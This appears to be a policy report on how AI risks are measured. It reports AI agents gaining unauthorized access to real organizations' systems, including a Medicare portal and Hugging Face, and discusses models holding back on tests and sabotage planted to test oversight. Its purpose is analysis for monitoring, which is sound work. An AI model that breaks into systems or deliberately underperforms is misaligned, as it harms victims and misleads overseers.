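California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is about as narrow as SB 53 and also does not require publication. The EU's AI Act has two reporting channels. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must report to national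 authorities once the rules for those systems apply. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the two sets of reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would call serious.

### Outside investigators

Some reports come from people outside the company whose model was involved. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on 16 July, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible (KQED). METR later investigated the agents' conduct and published its own report. Independent researchers also look for faults in AI products, and one of their sites is the largest source for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents. According to its paper, the registry's counts depend on who publishes, so they can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen, and people seldom report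 the controls that worked.

Investigators like METR usually arrive after someone else has discovered an incident, and they probably depend on the company for logs. They can correct the company's account of a known incident, but they are less likely to find an unknown one. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board collects data on incidents. McGregor says no government has a comparable system for AI.

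### How late the 2026 reports were

Four incidents that became public in 2026 show how long a report can take. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack on 11–13 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organizations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the earliest of the tests involved to April. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies in May, according to the Ukrainian news article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). In the fourth incident, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

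| Incident | When it happened | Who told whom, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face told the public, 16 July | 3–5 days |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | Anthropic told the public, 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
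| Google model and three companies | May | Google confirmed it, September | 3–5 months |

The only short delay is in the case where the victim reported the incident. The delay was long in the Medicare case, where the government learned of the incident only from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email, and the public found out on 23 September.

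If a rule had given OpenAI 15 days from 12 August to report, the deadline would have passed two weeks before the email. But a reporting deadline can't shorten the 55 days before 12 August, about two thirds of the delay, unless it also makes companies search their records sooner. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

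That review also affects how a watcher should read the trend. When one incident prompts a company to search its old records, several more may become public within weeks, and a graph by publication date would show a surge in September for events from the spring. Publication dates can also put incidents in the wrong order. According to the Ukrainian article, people regard Google's incident in May as the first of its kind, although the tests in Anthropic's disclosure go back to April.

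For the most serious dangers, even a prompt report may be too late, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. A lack of incidents is also weak evidence of safety. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, though the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. But a few years without an attack set only a loose limit, just as fifty years without a large epidemic would do little to show which experts' forecasts were right.

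### When the incident happens during a test

The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google incidents all happened during the companies' own tests. The Medicare case is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* said it was not known whether the agent was being tested. According to Information Age, the agent was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, and OpenAI found the incident while reviewing evaluation and training runs.

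Anyone who counts a high score on a hacking test and an incident during that test as two separate warnings is counting one source twice, because the same model produced both in the same set-up and the same company kept the records. Both would overstate the danger of the product on sale if the test ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, and both would understate it if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

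A hacking test measures whether a model can complete the task. These incidents still revealed that models would also act against real organizations outside the test, which no score was designed to record. Here, the reports provided the kind of information that supporters of incident reporting hope for.

An incident report's independence depends partly on who noticed the event. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, so a fault in OpenAI's monitoring could not have hidden it. Discovery of the Medicare portal event depended on OpenAI's review, and if that review had missed it, the Australian government might still not know.

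### Was it the AI?

Even a prompt, complete report may not establish AI's role in the harm. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated". That rule is sensible for a collection of news articles, but it requires little evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm and the system involved is unavoidable.

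Incident reports can wrongly blame AI for a harm or miss its role. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and the database lists a lawsuit as an incident long before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed. But someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was fake. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem.

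Labelling by language models is another possible source of error. OpenAI's models select which events enter the OECD monitor, and *Whose Risks Count?* used language models to label its incidents and company filings. I know of no evidence that these models are biased towards their makers. But if they tend to misclassify a certain kind of harm, several datasets could have the same gap, which would be a common-cause failure.

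### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Statisticians have a way to estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 are on both. List B therefore contains 12 of the 60 incidents on list A, or 20%. If B has also caught 20% of all incidents, and its 40 entries are that 20%, the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200.$$

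Together the lists have 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the lists share only 12 incidents. Chapman's corrected version of the formula gives a total of 191, with a 95% interval of roughly 118 to 265.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Two lists compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose 200 incidents happened, but only 100 reached the press, and both lists draw only on press reports. List A includes 60 incidents and list B includes 40. If the two selections from the press reports are independent, the expected overlap is 24 incidents, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. That estimate covers only the incidents that reached the press and misses the other 100.

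This is the positive covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula again. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of all incidents that the two lists catch, the estimate comes out at about

$$N \times \frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}}.$$

In the example, $p_A p_B$ is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the covariance is also 0.06, so the estimate is half the true total.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the databases describe the same event so differently that a researcher recognizes only 8 of 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Duplicates in the OECD monitor would also inflate it, unless someone removed them first. Two lists with different specialities, such as English-language and Spanish-language news, would share few entries and make the estimate far too high.

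No published study appears to have used this method on AI incidents, although researchers have applied it elsewhere. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compared two automatic searches of 2,000 betting markets. One found 49 relevant markets and the other found 56, with 30 in common, which gave an estimated total of 91. Because the searches were likely to miss the same markets, the paper treats this estimate as a check on the searches, not as a true total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) extends the method to several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. With three or more lists, statisticians can test for some kinds of dependence between them, but not for a flaw that hides the same incidents from every list.

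With the existing AI databases, the method would probably give only a lower limit on the number of incidents. The MIT tracker could not serve as a second list, because all its entries are also in the AI Incident Database and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing incidents. Reports that companies file under SB 53 would make a better second list, since they don't depend on press coverage. But they would cover only the narrow class of events that the law defines, and only California could do the matching, because outsiders see no individual reports.

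## Which combinations share the fewest assumptions

People monitoring AI can compare whole measurement methods the way they compare two lists of incidents. Two indicators protect best when they rely on different assumptions.

The table shows how far each method needs each of nine assumptions. "Partly" usually means that some forms of the method need the assumption and others don't. The marks are judgements made for this report, and nobody has measured them. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sums that follow.

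| Assumption | Benchmark | Randomized trial | Usage and economic data | Expert judgement | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks stand for reality | Needed: the score covers only the chosen tasks | Partly: people do real work, but often a simplified version | Not needed: the work is real | Not needed: experts can allow for the gap | Not needed: the event is real |
| The model behaves in the test as outside it | Needed: it may recognize the test | Partly: the questions come from real people, but a model could still hold back | Not needed: there is no test | Not needed: experts run no test | Partly: some incidents happen during tests |
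| The version studied is the one that matters | Partly: testers can run the newest model, but its tools improve later | Needed: newer models appear before the trial ends | Needed: the data cover only models in use | Not needed: experts can consider future models | Needed: the next model may fail differently |
| The people studied resemble those who matter | Not needed: nobody takes part | Needed: students stand in for attackers | Partly: one company's customers are not everyone | Partly: few staff answer surveys | Not needed: these are the people involved |
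| The developer supplies honest access or data | Partly: outsiders can test released models alone | Partly: researchers may need safeguards off and a fixed version | Partly: company records need it, official statistics don't | Partly: staff surveys need it, outside panels don't | Partly: victims can report too |
| Somebody foresaw the danger | Needed: somebody has to write the task | Needed: somebody has to choose the task | Partly: averages can move unexpectedly, but somebody picks the categories | Partly: somebody has to ask the question | Not needed: the event reveals it |
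| Somebody noticed the event | Not needed: testers go looking | Not needed: researchers go looking | Partly: hidden AI use goes uncounted | Not needed: experts can judge beforehand | Needed: otherwise there is no report |
| The judgement does not derive from another indicator | Not needed: the score comes from the model's answers | Not needed: the result comes from the participants' work | Partly: ratings of exposed jobs use estimates of AI's abilities | Needed: experts read test results | Not needed: the report starts from an event |
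| AI-based scoring is right | Partly: AI models grade some benchmarks | Not needed: people can judge the results | Partly: AI models sort conversations | Not needed: people make the forecasts | Partly: AI models sort some databases |

The mark for foresight depends on who collects the reports. A public database can accept an incident of a kind that nobody expected, but a law has to define in advance what companies must report. SB 53 reports would therefore be marked "needed" for foresight. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law for roughly that reason.

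### All ten pairs

A method gets 2 points for each assumption marked "needed" and 1 for each marked "partly". A pair shares an assumption only as far as both methods need it, so the pair gets the lower of their two scores. For example, benchmarks need somebody to have foreseen the danger (2 points) and usage data partly need this (1 point), so the pair gets 1 point. Adding the points for all nine assumptions gives each pair a total from 0 to 18.

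| Pair | Shared points | Where they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and incident reports | 1 | Developer's honesty |
| Benchmarks and experts | 2 | Developer's honesty, foresight |
| Trials and experts | 3 | People studied, developer's honesty, foresight |
| Benchmarks and usage data | 4 | Version, developer's honesty, foresight, AI scoring |
| Benchmarks and incident reports | 4 | Behaviour in tests, version, developer's honesty, AI scoring |
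| Trials and incident reports | 4 | Behaviour in tests, version (2), developer's honesty |
| Usage data and experts | 4 | People studied, developer's honesty, foresight, derived judgement |
| Trials and usage data | 5 | Version (2), people studied, developer's honesty, foresight |
| Usage data and incident reports | 5 | Version (2), developer's honesty, noticing, AI scoring |
| Benchmarks and trials | 6 | Tasks, behaviour in tests, version, developer's honesty, foresight (2) |

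Benchmarks and laboratory trials with students share the most assumptions, though they look very different, because in both somebody decides in advance which danger to look for and sets a task to represent it. Usage data and incident reports also overlap heavily, because both describe models that people have already used, and neither reveals much about the next model.

Changing any single mark by one step moves a pair's total by at most 1 point, so benchmarks and trials would still have the highest total, or tie for it, and experts and incident reports would still have the lowest. The order of the pairs in between is much less secure.

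The low totals for experts depend on the eighth assumption, that their judgement doesn't derive from the other indicator. If it does, their judgement also depends on all of that indicator's assumptions. The total for benchmarks and experts then rises from 2 to 9, which is every point that benchmarks have. With trials it rises from 3 to 9, with usage data from 4 to 8, and with incident reports from 1 to 7. Experts can therefore be the best or the worst partner for another method, depending on whether their judgement derives from it.

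### Benchmarks with expert forecasts

A risk-modelling method from Murray and colleagues shows how closely an expert forecast can follow a benchmark. For each quantity in a model of cyberattacks, they pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group using that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Joining the answers gives a curve that anyone can use to estimate a new model's risk from its benchmark result.

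Suppose the experts give a figure of 10% for a model that gets as far as the second task and 30% for one that gets as far as the fourth. A model that could solve the fourth task but deliberately stops at the second is then rated at 10%. Asking more experts would not correct this figure, because the error comes from the test result and not from their judgment.

Here the benchmark estimates what the model can do, and the experts estimate what follows from that. Adding the experts makes the benchmark more useful but provides no redundancy, because the result is sound only if both are right. If each is right 70% of the time, independently, both are right only 49% of the time.

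Murray and colleagues relied on benchmarks because uplift trials are expensive and their results soon go out of date, while incident reports involving AI were too scarce for this kind of analysis. They also had a language model rank the benchmark tasks by difficulty, and its ranking largely matched that of human experts. For the expert estimates, they tried language models as well as people. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. In the table, a panel of language models would also depend on the assumption that AI-based scoring is right.

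Forecasts of dates can also depend on benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The first two reasons the project lists are that METR had adopted a new version of its time-horizon tests and had tested new models. Anyone who counted the rising time horizon and the earlier forecast as two warnings would have counted some of the evidence twice.

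Experts do bring knowledge of their own. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities from a model of attacks without AI, along with the reasoning for them, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. He objected to all three false ones. But he was only one reviewer, and the questions were about attackers and defences, which he knew from his own work. He probably had much less independent knowledge of what an unreleased AI model could do.

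Jackson and colleagues think that risk modellers increasingly turn to experts partly to compensate for the weaknesses of existing tests. Modellers therefore rely on experts most where test results are poor, and on those questions the experts often have little else to go on. Experts are most useful as a second source on who would attack, how defenders would respond and how much damage would follow. They are a second source on what the model can do only to the extent that they have used it themselves or seen evidence other than the benchmark.

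### Benchmarks with independent incident or economic data

The marks for usage data and incident reports cover both company records and sources outside the companies. If the watcher uses only outside sources, such as human-sorted incident reports that victims publish about real-world attacks, the total shared with benchmarks falls from 4 points to 1. These reports don't depend on the developer's honesty, AI scoring or the model behaving normally in a test. The remaining point is for the assumption that the version studied is the one that matters.

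Official economic statistics, such as the Census Bureau's business survey or employment figures from unemployment-insurance records, don't depend on the developer's honesty or on AI scoring either. Their overlap with benchmarks falls from 4 points to 2. The remaining points are for the version and for foresight, since somebody still has to decide which occupations or kinds of firm to track.

Errors in benchmarks usually don't affect economic data, and errors in economic data usually don't affect benchmarks. A wrong answer key in a benchmark doesn't change how many firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, and the Bureau's reworded survey question didn't change any benchmark score. A model that recognizes a test and holds back doesn't change the number of young programmers on company payrolls. The two methods also tend to be good at detecting different dangers, with benchmarks better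 at catching sudden new abilities and economic data better at catching slow changes. This difference is the condition for the negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

Publicity can still connect these measures. A record score may lead more firms to try AI and more journalists to look for AI in the stories they cover, so adoption and incident counts could rise partly because of the score. If the score was wrong, all three would mislead in the same direction. This effect is probably weak for unemployment-insurance records and stronger for newspaper reports.

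The choice of source matters more than the choice of method. If the watcher had used incidents that a company found during its own hacking tests, the overlap with benchmarks would have been larger than in the pair table, because both would depend on the same model, test set-up and records. Pairing benchmarks with economic studies that rate jobs by what AI models can do in tests would also bring back some of the benchmarks' assumptions.

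Benchmarks and economic data can also miss the same danger for different reasons. If a model deliberately underperformed on tests of pathogen knowledge and then helped a single customer, the benchmarks would understate its ability, and one customer's use would be too small to show up in economic data. An incident report might reveal the danger, but perhaps only after an attack.

### Why a count is not a probability

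A pair of indicators that shares one assumption can be more likely to fail together than a pair that shares five. Suppose both indicators in a pair miss a danger whenever an assumption they share fails. If a pair shares five assumptions that each fail for 1 danger in 100, those failures make it miss at most 5 dangers in 100. A pair whose only shared assumption fails for 1 danger in 5 misses 20 in 100 because of it.

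The points also don't account for the direction of the error. When an assumption fails, it can raise one indicator and lower the other, and their disagreement alerts the watcher to a problem. Bishop reported such a failure in the reactor software, where one program could only wrongly output 1 and the other could only wrongly output 0. For a watcher who wants to avoid missed warnings, the shared assumptions that matter are the ones whose failure keeps both indicators from giving a warning.

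One way to include probability is to give more weight to the assumption the watcher thinks most likely to fail. The next table counts one assumption five times and leaves the others unchanged. The weight of five is arbitrary, and the table only illustrates how much the order can change.

| Pair | Equal weights | Behaviour in tests × 5 | Foresight × 5 | Version × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and incident reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
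| Benchmarks and experts | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Trials and experts | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Benchmarks and usage data | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Benchmarks and incident reports | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Trials and incident reports | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Usage data and experts | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Trials and usage data | 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Usage data and incident reports | 5 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Benchmarks and trials | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
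| Benchmarks and experts who rely on them | 9 | 17 | 17 | 13 |

If all assumptions have the same weight, benchmarks overlap as much with usage data as with incident reports. Usage data is the better partner for benchmarks if the main worry is that models will behave differently in tests, and incident reports are better if it is a danger that nobody has thought of. Expert judgement is the most attractive partner if the main worry is the next version of a model, because experts can at least consider a model that does not exist yet. But if the experts only extrapolate from benchmarks, pairing their judgement with benchmarks is among the worst choices in every column.

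Someone monitoring AI who can't decide which failure is most likely could combine benchmarks, official statistics and victims' reports. The only assumption all three depend on, fully or partly, is that the version studied is the one that matters.

### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

Few published proposals combine several methods on purpose. In one that does, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, in four groups, for tracking how far AI has taken over AI development. They expect the measures to make up for one another's weaknesses. The last column gives the nearest of the five methods.

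| Group | Measures | Nearest method |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI research ability; the same tasks done by AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; planted sabotage, to see whether oversight catches it; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Benchmark, with one trial |
| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Expert judgement |
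| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Usage data, incident report |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company uses its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Economic data |

The set includes all five methods, so it is more varied than the benchmarks that provide most of today's data on the subject. But Chan and colleagues note that the comparison of teams and the computing-power measure both inherit the weaknesses of tests of AI research ability, including results that depend on how the testers set up the task. Three of the five experimental measures could therefore go wrong together.

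A larger overlap is in who holds the data. By my count, outsiders could get at least a rough figure for six measures: tests of research ability, team comparisons, misalignment tests, the computing-power trend, researcher numbers and the company's use of computing power. The other eight require the company's data or help. Every method in the assumption table depends partly on the developer's honesty, and these eight measures depend on it fully. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. Such a company could bias all eight in the same direction. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups check the results, or that companies hire outside organizations to collect the data by a standard procedure.

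Timing further limits the choice of combinations. Many of the measures record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that there may be much less time to act once these measures begin to look worrying. Tests of AI research ability can show changes earlier, so anyone who needs a warning before automation happens depends mostly on these tests and benefits from the more varied measures later.

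Some pairs work well together because one measure estimates how much the other misses. Suppose a company plants 100 acts of sabotage and its monitoring catches 60. If the same monitoring has caught 12 real attempts by AI systems, the true number may be about 12 / 0.6 = 20. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones. But the planted ones come from a model that researchers have instructed to misbehave in an artificial environment, and a model that acts on its own might hide better.

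Other pairs share more assumptions than they appear to. Computing's share of research spending can rise because AI agents are doing more of the work, because a training run is larger, or because chips cost more. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this measure with records of how the company uses its computing power, which would help to separate these explanations. But both measures probably come from the same internal accounts, and one automatic classifier might sort the computing jobs for both. If it labelled the work of AI agents as ordinary experiments, neither measure would show that agents were doing more of the work.

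All the indicators could also fail to give warning for a reason unrelated to data quality. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI does nearly all the research, but one human task, such as setting the direction, still limits progress. The indicators would show high automation and no acceleration. When AI takes over that last task, progress might speed up greatly while the indicators hardly move. The table has no row for the assumption that an indicator moves roughly in proportion to the danger.

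### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a smaller mixture of methods. In its August 2026 update, it estimated when the automated coder would arrive using three methods, which it calls anchors. The first extrapolates METR's time horizon to the level the forecasters associate with an automated coder. The others do the same with coding uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies) and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates. The project calls this a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts are robust, though it remains very uncertain.

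The uplift anchor has a simple version that shows where its inputs come from. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now doubles engineers' speed, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The time remaining is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

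which leads to the spring of 2028.

The estimate of present uplift combines several sources. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. He also considers a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave 4 and a researcher's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research as a whole. If the other inputs stayed the same, the wait would be about 44 months with the trial's figure and about 13 months with the staff survey's.

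The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, which gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. But the 1.25 is a median from a survey that selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

The project then lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey scored above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With the other inputs unchanged, this makes the date more than six months later. Kokotajlo himself uses a longer doubling time of 5 months, partly because he defers to two other researchers. The anchor that seems to come from staff experience therefore also depends on a benchmark index and expert judgement.

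The revenue anchor depends on the index even more directly. The project models revenue as a function of the index, with revenue so far growing tenfold for every 15 points, and then projects the index forward. The time-horizon anchor is itself a benchmark. All three anchors also use the same forecast of how fast AI capabilities will grow. If growth slows, all three dates move later, so their agreement does not protect against an error in that forecast.

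The forecasters also choose many of the inputs by judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines the earlier version of the project's model, which had 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which determines whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Whether this anchor agrees with the others therefore depends on the value chosen for that parameter.

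Kokotajlo says the three anchors gave basically the same answer independently, because he guessed the inputs first and the project calculated the dates afterwards. The project says its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but that subconscious bias towards their existing views is possible. One of them, Eli Lifland, looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Even without looking, a person who expects an automated coder around 2028 may choose moderately fast growth for everything.

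The closeness of the dates may be a reason for caution. According to a reader's quotation from the project's model page, the uplift anchor has a 10% chance of success by November 2026, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2031. Three independent estimates with that much uncertainty would often differ by a year or more. They could agree by luck, but shared inputs seem more likely.

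Revenue still adds some variety, because a model that cheats in METR's tests doesn't earn more from customers by doing so. Readers of the AI Futures Project's update objected that revenue can keep rising through wider adoption and generous financing while capability stands still, and that competition can hold revenue down while capability rises. These are real weaknesses, but they differ from a benchmark's. The project links revenue to the capability index so that the forecast can respond to a slowdown in computing power or a speedup in research. This probably makes the revenue forecast more realistic but less independent of the benchmarks.

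### If nobody can measure independence

A sceptic could call all of this guesswork, because the only way to establish that two indicators fail separately is to watch them face many real dangers, and few have been confirmed. Suppose two indicators faced 10 known dangers and both missed the same one. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%, which includes both the 9% expected under independence and the 30% expected under complete dependence in the earlier example. A study would need roughly 190 confirmed dangers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing independence from the 15.25% joint miss rate of the two similar benchmarks.

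Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty for risk models. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that an AI risk model covers have not happened, and the model is meant to help prevent them. They also think that disagreements between models with different assumptions help to identify which assumptions matter most. Past disagreements between indicators can be useful in the same way, even when nobody was in danger.

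Active Site's trial found that AI gave novices little of the help that biology benchmarks had suggested, so at least one error in the benchmarks did not affect the trial. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed automated tests, so the human reviewers noticed faults that the tests missed.

A disagreement between methods can also reveal an assumption missing from the table. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. This shows that staff surveys rely on people being able to judge their own productivity, an assumption that none of the nine rows covers. METR says this is the only study it knows of that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. More studies like it would be a fairly direct way to learn how two methods' errors relate, since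 they involve timing programmers at work and don't require a catastrophe to occur.

Comparing indicators can't reveal an error they all share, because they will agree. OpenAI learned that SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both had badly written tests by inspecting the problems, not by comparing the two scores. A pattern found on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to dangerous ones, because a model has less reason to conceal that it can fix a software bug than that it can help make a weapon.

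This evidence is enough to reject some claims of independence, but not to calculate a joint miss rate. If two indicators share an input, as the revenue and uplift anchors do, a watcher can know that they are not independent without observing any danger.

### What no combination removes

Combining more methods does not remove every shared assumption. All the evidence comes from existing models, while the decision is often about the next one. Trials, usage data and incident reports cover models that people have already used, and benchmarks can at best cover a model shortly before release. Experts can think about later models, but their knowledge of AI comes from earlier ones.

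Before release, anyone monitoring a model also depends on its developer. The available indicators are mostly benchmarks, trials, staff surveys and records of internal use, all of which need the company's cooperation. Official statistics and victims' reports do not, but they can cover a model only after people outside the company have used it or been harmed by it. The combinations that share the fewest assumptions therefore become available only after the company has decided to release the model.

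Every method would miss an ability that a model hid from everybody, including its users, until the model used it or somebody managed to draw it out. Benchmarks and trials would miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and incident reports would miss it too if it caused no event that anybody noticed. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill in a profession, could go undetected in this way unless some statistic happened to record them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current risk models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only the scenarios that somebody chose to model.

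It is also becoming harder to compare against a world without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without help from advanced models to become scarcer, because people will use AI in ways nobody can see. Incident reports and economic statistics will then lack a reliable baseline for estimating what AI has added. They suggest that recruiting people for uplift studies may be the only remaining way to estimate this, and those studies already have trouble finding people who will work without AI.

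Indicators can also fail together because the same model or people interpret them. If a company gives five unlike indicators to one language model to summarize, or to one committee that wants to release the product, an error by that model or committee affects all five. The American warning displays of 1979 had the same weak point.

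## What a mixture of methods costs and how to act when they disagree

Combining unlike methods means paying for each of them, waiting for the slowest and deciding what to do when they conflict. The best price data come from biology. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on Active Site's novice trial, writes in his post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, and he gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of skills that biology researchers use. A trial can therefore cost less than a benchmark.

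Surveys are much cheaper. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and paid about 70% of them an average of $200, or about $49,000 in total. That excludes the cost of the staff who designed the survey and analysed the answers, so the real gap is smaller than this figure suggests. METR also describes data from deployed systems as relatively cheap to collect, though this is especially true for a company that already holds the records.

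### How long the money lasts

Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model for little money, which spreads the building cost over many models. Righetti objects that much of a biology benchmark's value came from giving an all-clear while models scored below experts, and that models now overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. Dividing each cost by the time for which the result stays useful gives a fairer comparison:

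| | Total cost | Per year, if useful for 6 months | Per year, if useful for 1 year | Per year, if useful for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4M | $0.8M | $0.4M | $0.2M |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9M | $5.8M | $2.9M | $1.45M |
| Novice trial | $1.9M | $3.8M | $1.9M | $0.95M |

If an all-clear from LAB-Bench is good for six months and the trial's result holds for a year, the benchmark costs three times as much per year as the trial. The virology test is cheaper than the trial unless its useful life is less than about a fifth of the trial's. Its useful life as an all-clear may well have been that short, because OpenAI's o3 was already beating most virologists on the test in early 2025.

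But trial results also go out of date, and a benchmark that can no longer be used to rule out a risk can still rank models. For someone who mainly wants to know whether the newest model is better than the last one, benchmarks remain the cheaper choice.

### Why trials get more expensive

METR expects that trials comparing work with and without AI may cost more as AI improves, because the extra effort of doing the same work without AI keeps growing. Suppose a trial pays by the hour and assigns half the jobs to each condition. If a job takes 1 hour with AI and 1.2 hours without it, one job in each condition takes 2.2 paid hours. If the job takes 10 hours without AI, the pair takes 11 paid hours, so the same two measurements cost five times as much.

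People may also want more pay for work they have come to dislike. METR probably lost some participants and tasks in its second programming trial because it cut the pay. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, as in the first trial, the lower rate reduced the bill from about $240,000 to about $80,000.

Some ways of saving money weaken the evidence. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Others proposed a shared library of tasks, which would bring "huge economies of scale", and one suggested testing study designs on AI agents before recruiting people. Both ideas would probably help. Shared tasks would also make trials easier to compare, but the trials would be less independent, because one badly chosen task could mislead every trial that used it.

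Methods can also be linked through a shared funder. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Hong and colleagues report that the Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but that funders had no authority over the study's design. Companies that pay for both the benchmarks and the trials could influence what the public learns from either.

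### Staff and time

Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run operations. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, designing and piloting the laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting the 153 participants. He expects later trials to go faster because the team has learned how to run them.

Even a fast trial takes longer than the days or few weeks that companies typically have between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks, during which four leading models came out, and published their paper 180 days after the last session. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would fall several models behind its competitors, so in practice benchmarks inform the release decision and trial results arrive afterwards.

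### Results in different units

A benchmark gives a percentage of correct answers, a laboratory trial gives the share of people who finish a task, and a panel of forecasters gives a probability of disaster. Nobody can average these figures or plot them as one trend line.

Even results that seem to measure the same quantity can be hard to compare. The programmers who returned for METR's second trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The median respondent to METR's survey reported being 3 times as fast. Survey respondents may exaggerate, and the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR also points out that "speed" can refer to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they choose now that they have it, and the second meaning gives a larger number.

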